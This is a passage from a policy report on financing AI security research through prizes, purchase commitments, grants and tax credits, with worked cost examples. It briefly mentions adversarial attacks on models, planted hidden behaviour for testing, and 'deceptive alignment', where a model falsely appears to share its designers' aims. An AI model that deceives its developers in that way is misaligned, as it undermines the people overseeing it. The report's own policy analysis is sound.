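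DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, also added $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real-world software. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw. The teams have continued since. Woeste credits the Fuzzing Brain system alone with finding 62 flaws in 26 projects, which have fixed 36 of them. Some of the 62 may also be in DARPA's count.

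Operators of critical infrastructure, such as water companies, have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others couldn't get permission to use them. The main contest paid teams to build the tools but not to get operators to try them.

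It's also unclear how much of this the market would have produced anyway. AI companies now offer similar tools, and *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* (Johnson, 2026) describes an OpenAI model built to find and repair flaws. The finalists argue that their open-source systems are far cheaper to run, but they have an interest in saying so. Companies would very probably have built the expensive versions without the contest, so its most plausible lasting contribution is a set of free tools for projects with little money.

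### The Reliable AI Research Act

The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), a bill in Congress, would require the Department of Homeland Security to start prize competitions in AI security, including at least one on interpretability and one on adversarial robustness, within 270 days of the bill becoming law. Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced it in December 2025, and Representative August Pfluger introduced a House companion in September 2026.

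The Senate bill would authorise $10 million in total for fiscal 2026 to 2030, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026) calls the $10 million some of the first significant federal funding for the basic science of AI security, although NSF's partnership on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was twice as large. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, lists no action on the Senate bill after its introduction.

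Robustness is the easier of the two goals to judge objectively. The bill defines it as the degree to which a model resists attacks that would make it produce incorrect, restricted or harmful outputs. The department could count successful attacks, and the bill lets it run a separate phase for attackers. If it paid them for each success, they would have a reason to try hard. The test would also need to include ordinary tasks, because a model could resist every attack by refusing every request, which would make it useless.

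A good score would still apply only to the kind of attack tested. If a model blocks all of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks, the sponsor can be 95% confident that it fails against no more than about 0.3% of attacks of that kind. The result doesn't show how the model would handle an attack that someone invents the following month.

The bill's definition of interpretability is a more promising basis for a contest than its judging criteria. Part of the definition concerns how well people understand how a model's outputs change with its inputs. Organisers could ask entrants to predict those changes and score the predictions, much as NIST scored the detectors in TrojAI. But a team could train a second model to imitate the first and make good predictions without understanding either. The organisers could make that harder by also planting hidden behaviour in a model and asking entrants to locate its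 cause.

The bill doesn't require any such test. Instead, the department would have to consider whether an entry advances broadly applicable principles, has practical value in high-risk uses, and is likely to create standards. These criteria are sensible, but applying them requires opinions and forecasts. The judges would be making the kind of decision a grant panel makes, but after the entrants had already spent their money.

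The robustness competition has a financing problem too, because the bill calls for entrants to develop "capable" AI models. If running the competitions cost $2 million, each would have $4 million for prizes. With 20 equally good entrants, the average winnings would be $200,000, far too little to train an advanced model from scratch. University teams would have to modify a model with public weights, while AI companies could enter products they already have. Free computing and early awards for good plans would help, as they did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

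### Do prizes increase research?

There is little good evidence. Rethink Priorities reviewed the research on prizes offered in advance and found only one study that established a causal effect on patenting. The paper by Brunt and colleagues is an earlier version of that study. Even Challenge Works (2026), which designs and runs prizes, says evidence is still emerging on whether they produce innovation that would not otherwise have occurred.

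Brunt and colleagues studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held contests for farm machinery from 1839 to 1939. Inventors submitted 15,032 entries and won 1,986 awards. The Society could withhold a prize if no entry was good enough. In 1877 its judges refused to award a gold medal for a machine that binds sheaves of corn, and a year later they gave it to an improved model.

From 1856 to 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed cycle. If it had instead chosen fields where inventors were already making progress, comparing fields with and without prizes could mislead. The fixed cycle is unlikely to have matched the timing of inventions that would have come anyway, so a rise in patents when a field's turn came was probably due to the prizes.

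From 1856 to 1872, each additional medal raised patents in its field by about 8%, and a gold medal by 12% to 16%. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. But the study found no statistically clear effect on patents over the whole century, and some of the 1856 to 1872 results weaken when the analysis includes both medals and money.

Inventors who appear repeatedly in the records were no more likely to switch into a field when it offered prizes, which suggests that the extra patents did not come at the expense of other farm machinery. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some inventors may have delayed their work until their field's turn for prizes came, or patented inventions they would otherwise have left unpatented.

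Medals worked because winners could advertise them and sell more machines. The prize money covered only about a third of the price of a single machine, so it can't have been the main attraction. Medals could also work for a company selling secure AI agents, since a government's seal of approval could be worth more to it than the prize money. They are poorly suited to theoretical research on how models reach their outputs, because nobody can sell the resulting theory and a medal doesn't pay for computing time.

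*Prestige and Profit*, a study of the Royal Society of Arts' prizes between 1750 and 1850, is less encouraging. The society at first refused prizes to patented inventions, and inventors with commercially valuable ideas typically chose patents instead. A modern prize that requires open-source release could deter similar inventors. DARPA's open-source requirement evidently didn't deter Theori, which now sells a commercial version of its system, but it's harder to know how many companies stayed away.

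The size and number of prizes also affect what people try. NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* summarises a randomised trial by Joshua Graff Zivin and Elizabeth Lyons. A single large prize drew riskier, more original ideas than several smaller prizes with the same total value. The trial compared two kinds of prize for proposals, so it can't show whether either would work better than a grant. A single prize also makes the financing problem worse, because only one entrant is paid.

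### Purchase commitments and focused teams

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy, at a set price, a product that does not yet exist. In the best-known example, several governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2009 towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers already had suitable vaccines in late development, so the pledge probably did more for production than for research.

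For AI security, the product might be a computing cluster that protects a model's weights from theft even by a foreign intelligence service. Suppose the government promises to buy 50 secure units at $3 million each, and each costs $2 million to make. A successful developer would earn $50 million before research costs. If it has an 80% chance of meeting the specification, it can spend up to $40 million on research and still break even on average. But if it expects to share the orders equally with a rival, the limit falls to $20 million, and the promise may attract no developers if the research would cost more than that.

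Unlike a prize, this purchase commitment gives the government 50 working units, and the developer has to solve manufacturing problems as well as design problems. The developer must also believe that the government will pay. A US agency generally cannot commit money that Congress has not provided, and a company has little reason to spend $40 million in the hope that a future budget will cover the purchase. Setting the money aside at the start would solve this. The specification is a harder problem, because attackers may find a way around it before the first unit arrives, and the government would still have to pay.

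A focused research organisation is closer to a grant. It is a temporary non-profit with a full-time team and one technical goal, usually one too large for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a start-up. One such organisation has developed Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, since 2023. Twenty people at $300,000 a year each, including equipment, would cost $30 million over five years. That would pay for 60 studies like the university team's, so the goal needs to be one that 60 separate teams couldn't reach.

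*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes choosing the instrument by how mature the technology is. NSF would use fast grants for basic questions, such as why new abilities emerge as models grow. The government would support focused research organisations and make purchase commitments where clear technical milestones exist, as with secure computing clusters. DARPA and IARPA would run the riskier projects related to national security.

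The maturity of a research area is a good starting point, but it isn't enough to choose between a prize and a purchase commitment. A prize suits a goal that judges can test when nobody knows which method will reach it. A purchase commitment also needs a buyer with a use for the product and a specification that will still make sense on delivery. Most interpretability research currently meets neither set of conditions. A university study of attacks on AI agents would need a grant at first, though it could produce a test good enough to support a prize later.

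Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could begin without new legislation by moving 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money to security and assurance. That share of the $3.3 billion that non-defence agencies spent on AI research and development in fiscal 2025 would be $165 million to $330 million a year, compared with an average of $2 million a year under the Reliable AI Research Act. The value of the shift would depend on which other AI research projects the agencies cut to fund it.

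## How does tax relief treat this research now, and what has been proposed?

Tax relief already pays for some AI security research without officials having to choose the projects. The federal research credit will cost the US government an estimated $188.9 billion in revenue over fiscal 2025 to 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). That is nearly $38 billion a year, more than ten times what the non-defence agencies spent on AI research and development in fiscal 2025. But the credit covers every industry, and the published figures don't show how much of it goes to AI security.

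### Relief for research in general

American companies get a tax deduction and a tax credit for research. Congress added the deduction to the Internal Revenue Code in July 2025 as section 174A, *Domestic research or experimental expenditures*. It lets a company deduct the cost of "any" domestic research in the year it pays for it. PwC's *Section 174A restores optionality to tax treatment of US research activities* (2025) explains that this includes the cost of developing software.

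The timing of the deduction matters a lot to companies that spend most of their income on research. From 2022 to 2024 they had to spread it over five years, starting in the middle of the first year, so they could deduct only a tenth of the cost in that year. A company with $100 million of revenue and $100 million of research costs would now owe no tax. Under the earlier rule it owed tax on $90 million in the first year, or $18.9 million at the 21% rate, despite making no profit.

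Under the most popular method of calculating the section 41 research credit, a company receives 14% of the amount by which its research spending exceeds half its average for the previous three years. A company that spends a steady $100 million a year gets 14% of $50 million, or $7 million. The Congressional Research Service estimates that an extra dollar of research earns 8.2 cents of credit on average, partly because it raises the baseline for later years. The company must also reduce its deduction by the amount of the credit, which leaves it with about 6.5 cents per extra dollar.

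To qualify for the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for increasing research activities*, research must involve experiments and be intended to help develop a new or improved product or process. Greater reliability counts as a purpose, so a company that develops a filter against hidden instructions has a good claim. The company can count researchers' wages and rented computers towards the credit, but not computer chips it buys for itself.

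Some of the exclusions make it harder to claim the credit for security research. The credit doesn't cover routine testing, so a company could claim for inventing a new way to attack its own agents but probably not for running the same attacks on every release. It also excludes research on a product after commercial production begins, so a company that studies a flaw in a model already on sale might have to show that the work is part of developing a new version. Research in the social sciences doesn't count either, which rules out most work on why people trust AI systems too much.

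Britain's main relief, the "merged scheme", is simpler. It began in April 2024 and gives companies a credit of 20% of qualifying costs, according to HM Revenue and Customs' guidance, *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief*. The credit is taxable, so it is worth 15% of those costs to a company that pays the main 25% rate of corporation tax. The guidance's justification for the relief is that research benefits outsiders, but the rate doesn't depend on how large those benefits are. For example, work on better graphics for a video game earns the same 20% as work on a defence that every AI company can copy.

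### Why a uniform rate doesn't favour security

Suppose an AI company has one free team and two possible projects, each costing $1 million. One would make its model more capable and return $1.5 million. The other is the shared defence from the earlier example, which would return $0.8 million to the company.

At 8.2%, the credit adds $82,000 to the pre-tax profit from either project. The capability project is still $700,000 more profitable, and the shared defence still loses $118,000. The immediate deduction doesn't help either, because the tax saved on the cost is in proportion to the tax later due on the return.

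A uniform credit can still increase total security research if it makes some borderline projects profitable. The shared defence would need a rate above 20%. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the general credit should rise to 14% if research is worth twice as much to society as to the company, and to 21% if it is worth four times as much. The 21% rate would be just enough for the shared defence, but it would also apply to research on engines, drugs and more capable AI. If the cost rose in proportion to the rate, going from 8.2% to 21% would add roughly $59 billion a year, even if companies did no extra research. A credit for security research alone could cost far less, if the government could define what qualifies.

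### Does any country pay more for AI?

South Korea gives higher rates of tax relief to technologies on two official lists, one for "new growth" technologies and a more generous one for "national strategic" technologies. Asia Business Daily's *Special Tax Law to Boost Private AI Investment Passes National Assembly* reported that the National Assembly moved AI from the first list to the second in February 2025. Its *Expanded AI Tax Benefits... Tax Credits for K-Webtoon Production Costs* reported that the government then promised, in that year's tax reform, to name various AI technologies on the strategic list, with relief of up to 50%.

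The higher rate applies to AI in general. SeoulTech's *인공지능 연구개발, 투자 촉진을 위한 합리적 지원 방안 검토*, a study for the finance ministry on AI tax support, says the rules had covered only five groups of AI technologies, including learning and inference, language understanding and visual understanding. Most of these make a model more useful. Bloomberg Tax's *South Korea Gazettes Presidential Decree* (2026) reports that a February 2026 decree extended the research credit to some spending on AI data. Companies buy most of their data to improve their models' abilities.

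Information security research may also qualify for a higher rate than the ordinary one. The new-growth list covers 284 technologies in 14 fields, according to Financial News (2026), and one of its long-standing fields is next-generation software and security. But security research could still be at a disadvantage. If a company received 40% tax relief on a language project and 30% on a security project, $1 million of research would cost it $600,000 for the language project and $700,000 for the security project. No country seems to offer a higher rate specifically for research on keeping AI systems secure or under human control.

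### The 25% credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that later called for public research after the Hugging Face hack, proposed such a rate in March 2025. Its memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, calls for a 25% credit for AI companies that meet three conditions.

- They must spend more on qualifying research than they did the year before.
- They must publish their findings, with redactions where publication would be dangerous.
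- They must maintain a public safety framework that describes how they assess risks, protect their systems and respond to incidents.

Eight areas of research would qualify: AI security, safety, alignment, transparency, governance, data privacy, bias and fairness, and collaboration between people and AI. This list is much broader than AI security research as this report defines it. A company could spend its whole qualifying budget on making its assistant easier to work with, an improvement its customers would pay for anyway. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme with advice from NIST and other agencies. It would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

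ARI's explainer illustrates the credit with an imaginary company, Matrix, which has $1 billion of pre-tax income and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, multiplies the $40 million by 25% to get $10 million, but then treats that $10 million as untaxed income. That makes it a deduction, which is worth much less to Matrix than a $10 million credit.

| | No incentive | $10 million credit | $10 million of exempt income |
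|---|---|---|---|
| Taxable income | $1 billion | $1 billion | $990 million |
| Tax at 21% | $210 million | $210 million | $207.9 million |
| Credit | – | $10 million | – |
| Tax due | $210 million | $200 million | $207.9 million |
| Saving | – | $10 million | $2.1 million |
| Saving as a share of the $40 million | – | 25% | 5.25% |

Haykel offers the exemption only as an example of how the credit might work, and the memo describes a "tax credit" throughout, so ARI probably meant a true credit, which is worth more. Congress would have to settle the point, because a true 25% credit would make the shared defence profitable but the exemption would not, even on top of the existing research credit.

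Other designs fall in between. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests letting companies deduct an extra 50% of their safety researchers' salaries. At a 21% tax rate, the extra deduction would be worth 10.5% of those salaries.

The publication rule is the best part of ARI's proposal, because it would spread the benefit that justifies the subsidy. It would also help outsiders judge what the subsidy paid for. The rule could put off a company whose defence is valuable because rivals lack it, but that company already has a commercial reason to do the work.

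The safety framework requirement would probably change what companies do less. Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have public frameworks, so the companies most likely to claim the credit would have little more to do. The requirement could matter more to a smaller developer that has never written a framework.

The total cost would depend heavily on what counts as qualifying research. If 2% of the $62.4 billion that companies spent on their own AI research and development in 2023 qualified, a 25% credit would cost $312 million a year. Under a broader definition by which 10% qualified, it would cost $1.56 billion. Spending has surely grown since 2023, so both figures are probably low.

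The IRS has little information to check such claims. Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies* explains that, from the 2026 tax year, most large claimants must break down their research spending by product or other "business component". A company could report $500 million for its next model without showing how much it spent on making the model more capable and how much on making it secure. Adding a line for security spending to the form would take little effort and would give Congress a much better estimate of that spending before it committed to a credit.

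### Rewards for buyers, and taking relief back

In the law review article *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel (2026) propose a broader system that combines a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a way to recover tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. They argue mainly that American policymakers see AI as a race with China and resist anything that slows American companies down, but that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

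The proposed research credit is modeled on the orphan drug credit, which Congress created in 1983 to encourage companies to develop drugs for rare diseases. Drug companies had plenty of money but spent it on more common diseases. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues that AI companies are in the same position, and that a credit would affect which project gets the next team of engineers or cluster of chips. This is a good answer to the objection that rich companies don't need help. The comparison is weaker on deciding what qualifies, because officials can identify a rare disease by counting patients but have no equally simple test for safety research. Arbel acknowledges the problem and replies that companies have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research for a modest subsidy.

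Computing time is a further difficulty. Arbel's example of misplaced priorities is OpenAI, which promised its safety team 20% of its computing power and, by Arbel's account, gave it 1% to 2%. If a new credit used the same cost rules as section 41, a company that rents computers could claim for the time its safety team uses, but a company that owns its chips could not. Yet chips are equally scarce at both companies, and safety research takes up computing time that paying customers could use. A credit meant to shift computing time to safety research would need a rule for valuing time on a company's own chips.

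The buyers' incentive resembles tax relief for energy-efficient appliances. Arbel suggests a business might get back, say, 10% of what it pays for a certified AI service. A customer that spends $1 million a year would save $100,000. If certification brought a developer $200 million of extra sales at a 30% profit margin, the developer could spend up to $60 million to meet the standard. The incentive would also reach foreign developers that sell to Americans but owe no US tax.

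Even without the tax relief, certification could help buyers, who can't otherwise tell secure software from insecure software. But the relief would be an expensive way to fund research. If certified services had $2 billion of sales, the government would pay out $200 million, much of it to customers who would have bought the same services anyway. The developer would do new research only if existing methods couldn't meet the standard. Arbel wants the certificate to cover resistance to "deceptive alignment", in which a model falsely appears to share its designers' aims. There is no reliable test for that yet, so the first certificates would have to cover simpler things.

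The last part of the system is meant to make companies pay for failures. Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), an earlier version of the article, proposed escalating tax penalties. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki's review of that draft, companies would pay surcharges for taking preventable risks and repay earlier tax benefits after a serious safety failure.

If recovering safety credits were the only penalty for an accident, a company that had claimed $10 million in credits could have to repay all of it, while a company that had done no safety research would owe nothing. Recovering ordinary research relief as well would mostly solve this problem, since nearly every AI developer claims some. But the penalty would still depend on past tax claims instead of the damage done, and fear of it could make companies slower to report accidents. The revenue would also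 be an unreliable source of research funding, because it would arrive only after an accident.

Narotzki's review mentions practical obstacles to the whole system. There are few accepted measures of AI safety, tax officials may lack the expertise to assess claims, and companies could lobby for weak standards or move abroad to avoid penalties. To address such obstacles, Eyal and Arbel proposed starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later.

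### Who could use a credit?

A company must owe tax to benefit from an ordinary credit. Suppose Matrix had made a $500 million loss instead of a $1 billion profit. It would owe no income tax, so it couldn't use its $10 million credit against that year's tax. Under the rules for existing business credits, it could apply the credit to the previous year's tax or save it for up to 20 years. If it first owed tax five years later, the credit would be worth about $6.2 million today at a 10% annual discount rate. The immediate deduction makes this problem more common because it lowers the taxable profits of companies that do a lot of research.

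Profitable companies can reach a limit too. A corporation's business credits can't exceed its net income tax minus 25% of the part of its regular tax above $25,000 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A company that owed $10 million in tax could therefore use about $7.5 million of credits that year.

Haykel suggests that a credit for loss-making developers could be refundable, transferable or tradeable. With a refundable credit, the government would pay Matrix the $10 million in cash. With a transferable one, Matrix might sell it to a profitable bank for $9.2 million, and the bank would use it to pay $10 million of tax. The government would give up $10 million either way, but $800,000 of the transferable credit would go to the bank. Refunds are the better choice unless Congress objects to paying cash to AI companies.

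American start-ups already have a limited form of refund. A company with no more than $5 million in gross receipts, and none from more than five years ago, can use up to $500,000 a year of its research credit to reduce its payroll taxes. That could help a small firm that tests AI agents for weaknesses, but it is far too little to affect a company training an advanced model. A House bill, described in congress.wiki's *Research and Development Tax Credit Expansion Act of 2025* (2025), would make part of the credit refundable against unemployment taxes as well. The site lists no progress since the bill was introduced in August 2025.

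Britain gives more relief to small companies that lose money. If research is at least 30% of such a company's spending, it can claim the cash credit described in *Work out your Research and Development tax relief*. A company with £1 million of qualifying costs receives 14.5% of 186% of that amount, about £270,000, if its loss is large enough. This is more than enough to make the shared defence worthwhile.

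A cap linked to payroll can limit the relief AI companies receive. Unless a company is exempt, its credit can't exceed £20,000 plus three times its relevant payroll taxes. A start-up with £400,000 of payroll taxes and £10 million of qualifying costs, mainly for computing, could receive at most £1.22 million, rather than the £2.7 million the formula would otherwise give it. The cap discourages abuse by companies with little real activity in Britain, but it also penalises research that needs a lot of computing but few staff.

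Universities and charities generally get no direct tax relief, because they owe no tax on their research. A refundable credit could in principle include them, but ARI's proposal is for developers of advanced models. A company can pay a university to do research and claim part of the cost. If it paid for the $500,000 study of attacks on AI agents, it could normally count 65% of the payment, or $325,000, toward the 14% credit, which would be worth at most $45,500. Spending the same amount on its own staff could earn it a credit of up to $70,000.

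A separate 20% credit covers payments to universities for basic research with no specific commercial aim. A company that already paid universities more than the required baseline could claim up to $100,000 for the study if it qualified as basic research. This credit is probably the part of the current tax code best suited to research on how models work, but few companies use it.

### A credit compared with a grant

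Once a tax credit exists, a company can start work immediately without writing a proposal, although it receives the money only after filing its tax return. Even a fast grant programme such as AISI's Challenge Fund takes two or three months to reach a decision. Creating a credit is much slower, since Congress has to pass a law and the Treasury has to define the research that qualifies, whereas an agency with available funds can sometimes announce a new grant programme within a few months.

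Grants give the government more control over the subject of research than tax credits do. DARPA can ask for ways to protect a group of agents when an attacker controls some of them, and reject proposals on other subjects. A company with a 25% credit would choose the most profitable qualifying projects, which are the ones it was most likely to do anyway. The Congressional Research Service finds little evidence to guide which industries or investments should get a higher credit. It also notes that government research, at least outside defence, seems to have higher returns to society than private research.

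The government can also limit the cost of grants in advance. A $10 million grant programme makes awards until the money runs out, while a tax credit pays everyone who qualifies. Congress could cap the credit, but companies would then be unsure whether they would receive it, so it would influence their plans less.

The strongest argument for a tax credit is that it would fund research by the leading AI companies' own staff on models that outsiders can't examine. It could also support many companies without a panel of experts to judge each project. Grants are better for universities, charities and new organisations. Companies couldn't combine the two for the same research, because the existing credit excludes any research that a government grant has already paid for.

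A credit may also be more stable than a grant. An agency can suspend a university's grants during a political dispute, but it can't easily withdraw a credit from companies that meet the legal conditions. However, the general research credit began in 1981 as a temporary measure and lapsed repeatedly before Congress made it permanent in 2015. Congress usually restored it retroactively, which rewarded companies for research they had already done but couldn't encourage more of it. ARI's ten-year limit would give companies time to plan and force Congress to review the results, though companies could face the same uncertainty in the final years.

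For $10 million, the government could give Matrix its credit or fund 20 university studies at $500,000 each. If none of the university studies would have happened otherwise, the credit buys more new research only if it causes more than $10 million of Matrix's $40 million in research spending.

### What became of the proposals

ARI wanted Congress to include its credit in the 2025 tax and spending bill. Axios reported that the group would lobby Republicans, who had almost no interest in new AI regulation and might find a financial incentive easier to accept. The bill, which President Trump signed on 4 July, restored the immediate deduction for all domestic research. This gave companies more relief for both capability and security work, but the bill didn't create a credit for AI security.

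The proposal from Eyal-Cohen and Arbel hasn't become law either, and Arbel was still arguing for it in April 2026. Some members of Congress have shown interest in related ideas. Representative Michael Guest, for example, has supported tax incentives for businesses that strengthen their cybersecurity. These incentives would mostly pay companies to install existing protections.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *will either the U.S. or UK enact a law granting tax incentives* (2025) asks forecasters whether either country will, before 2029, give tax relief to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. When the question opened in September 2025, no such legislation had got beyond the proposal stage. ARI's credit would not count because it requires no audit and depends instead on research spending and publication. A general cybersecurity incentive wouldn't count either. Since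 neither ARI's plan nor Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's seems to have become a bill, a special credit for AI security research looks unlikely in the next year or two.

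## Would a special tax credit buy new research or relabel old spending?

A special tax credit would probably both buy new research and lead companies to relabel old spending. General research credits increase research, but mainly in smaller firms that are short of cash, which doesn't describe the leading AI companies. Credits with narrower aims have also tempted companies to stretch the definition of what qualifies. The most useful evidence comes from British firms, drugs for rare diseases and Chinese manufacturers.

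### What ordinary credits achieve

In August 2008 Britain doubled the size limits for its more generous research relief, so a company could have up to €86 million of assets instead of €43 million. A company under the new limits could deduct an extra 75% of its research costs from taxable profits, or claim cash if it made a loss. Larger companies could deduct only an extra 30% and got no cash. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), in *Do tax incentives increase firm innovation?*, compared companies just above and just below the new asset limit. This regression discontinuity design relies on a company with €85 million of assets being much like one with €87 million. They used each company's assets in 2007, before the change, and found no sign that companies had lowered their reported assets to qualify.

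Research spending more than doubled among companies just below the limit, and patents rose by about 60%. The rise in patents is good evidence against relabelling, because reclassifying other spending as research doesn't produce more inventions. Companies working on similar technologies also patented more, which suggests a spillover. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that from 2006 to 2011 the British scheme produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of tax relief.

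The response was so large mainly because these firms had trouble raising money. Researchers can't serve as collateral for a loan the way machines can, so a small company may have a profitable project that nobody will finance. In the journal version, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023) show that the result came mainly from such firms, and that the effect on patents lasted up to seven years.

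Economists usually express the response as an elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in the cost of research increases research by 2%. The Congressional Research Service reports that older studies found an elasticity of around 1, while recent ones found 2 to 4. It estimates that the American credit lowers the annual cost of research capital by 8.6%, which would raise research by 8.6% to 34.3%.

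The higher figures are a poor guide to large companies. The OECD's *The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023), which uses data from 21 countries, finds that $1 of tax relief produces $1.60 of extra research in small companies, $1.40 in medium-sized ones and 40 cents in large ones. The OECD attributes the difference more to how much research a company was already doing than to its size. The leading AI developers already do an enormous amount of research, so the lower figure is more likely to apply to them.

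This also helps explain why studies of individual firms find bigger effects than studies of whole economies. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) points out that large, research-intensive companies are a small share of the firms that do research but receive most of the relief. In the United States, companies with at least $250 million of revenue made 14% of credit claims in 2013 and received 85% of the money.

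Suppose Matrix, the imaginary AI company with $40 million of qualifying research, receives a $10 million credit. If it responds like a typical large company, it does $4 million of extra research and keeps the other $6 million. The same $10 million could instead fund 20 university studies, which would add more new research than the credit if at least nine of them would not have happened without the funding.

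The $4 million of extra research might not justify the tax needed to fund the credit. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy another 25 cents, as assumed earlier, raising $10 million for the credit costs an extra $2.5 million. Research as valuable as the shared defence yields a net gain of 50 cents per dollar, or $2 million on the $4 million. If small firms received the $10 million and did $16 million of extra research, the gain would be $8 million. A refundable credit open to small companies that test AI agents or build security tools therefore looks like better value than one for the leading developers, provided the small companies' research is as useful.

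However, these figures could understate the effect of a special credit because they measure changes in a company's total research. Matrix could double its security research by moving a team from another project, without doing any more research overall. Unlike a general credit, a credit that covers only security gives it a reason to do that.

The OECD also found that credits increased development work more than three times as much as basic and applied research, so an AI credit would probably produce more filters and monitoring tools than theories of how models work. It found that companies responded nearly twice as strongly when loss-making ones could claim a refund.

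### The rare-disease credit

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 is a better test of whether a credit can change what rich companies study. It gave drug companies a credit for half the cost of rare-disease clinical trials. According to *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases*, the credit and the ordinary deduction together were worth about 70% of the cost. Congress cut the credit to 25% in 2017. The Act also gave each drug seven years of exclusive marketing for the rare disease, so the credit may not be solely responsible for the results.

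At first, a company had to show that a drug would be unprofitable. This is close to the ideal test for a subsidy, since it is meant to exclude work that would happen anyway. But proving that a drug would lose money was difficult and expensive, and companies hardly responded. In 1984 Congress added a much cruder test, under which a disease counted as rare if it affected fewer than 200,000 Americans. Trials then increased quickly. A simple rule may therefore achieve more than an ideal one that officials can't check.

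*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) measured the increase by comparing 1,023 rare diseases with 148 that were uncommon but above the limit. New trials for the rare diseases rose by 68% relative to the others. The data covered only three years before the 1984 change, so the estimate is less precise than it looks, but other companies' trials for uncommon diseases are a sensible comparison.

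*Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008) finds that the increase in trials lasted only for the more common of the rare diseases, which had enough patients. For the rarest, companies seem mostly to have developed drugs they had already discovered and shelved. A credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't create customers, so an AI credit would do more for research with some commercial use, such as protecting agents from hidden instructions, than for work on whether a future model might deceive its developers.

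Companies also claimed the credit for common diseases by testing drugs on subgroups of patients small enough to count as rare. If a disease has 300,000 patients, for example, a company can test its drug on a subgroup of 150,000. In *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, Yin (2009) estimates that drugs for such subgroups made up half of the total response to the Act. Some of this research was useful, because a drug may work much better in one group of patients than in another. Yin calculates that 10% of the research on these subgroups would have happened without the Act, or about 5% of the total response.

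The 2006 working paper was more critical, classing about a quarter of the trials generated by the Act as artificial subdivisions of diseases, including some that were new research but still shouldn't have qualified. Companies seldom subdivided diseases that were already rare, and doctors prescribed the resulting drugs well beyond the approved subgroups. Both patterns are hard to explain if the companies' only motive was better targeting.

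The practice has continued. *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases* (Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe, 2017) found that orphan drug designations roughly doubled in a decade, and that designations for subgroups of common diseases also increased. Companies moved the boundary of what counts as a rare disease even though officials can count patients, and the boundary of AI security research is much vaguer.

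### How Chinese companies relabelled costs

Under China's InnoCom programme, a small increase in reported research could bring a company a large tax cut. From 2008, the programme lowered the corporate tax rate from 25% to 15% for companies whose research spending reached a set share of sales: 6% for small companies, 4% for medium-sized ones and 3% for large ones.

A large manufacturer with sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million yuan and research spending of 29 million yuan would be 1 million yuan short of the research spending it needs to qualify. If its accountants reclassified 1 million yuan of business travel as research, it would save 10 million yuan in tax.

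*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found many companies clustered just above the three thresholds. Chinese accounts record research as one part of administrative expenses, and the other parts dropped suddenly at each threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues fitted a model to this pattern and estimate that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled spending.

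The estimate could be somewhat too high, because a company that actually moved money from travel to research would look the same in the data. Not all of the other 75.8% was new research either, since companies would have done some of it without the tax cut.

An American AI credit might lead to less relabelling than InnoCom did, because a 25% credit gives most companies a weaker incentive than a cut in the tax rate on all their profits. But AI companies would find relabelling easier. The Chinese companies had to pass off travel or office costs as research, while Matrix would only have to describe one kind of research as another, and the same people do both on the same computers.

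Arbel doubts that companies would disguise capability research for a modest subsidy, especially given the risk to their reputations. This doubt is reasonable for new capability projects but less persuasive for existing work. Matrix could relabel a $4 million project it was going to do anyway and collect $1 million without reassigning any researchers.

### What should qualify?

Three kinds of spending would cause particular trouble.

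Developers have to train their models to refuse harmful requests in order to sell them. A bank, for example, won't buy a chatbot that helps people commit fraud. A tax credit for this training on every new model would mostly subsidise work that happens anyway. Developing a method that withstands attacks existing methods don't should qualify, if the company publishes the results. If the new method adds $1 million to the cost of a $20 million training run that also teaches the model other things, only the $1 million should count.

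Interpretability is a harder case. Suppose researchers discover why a model loses track of long documents. The discovery improves the product, but the tools they built might also help reveal that a model is hiding its aims. Asking about the project's purpose won't determine whether it should qualify, because the researchers can honestly claim both purposes. A workable rule would cover the cost of building and testing tools that others can use, but not the cost of tuning the product with them. That would still subsidise some research that pays for itself. I would accept that waste rather than exclude interpretability, because basic research into how models work is among the work that companies have least reason to share.

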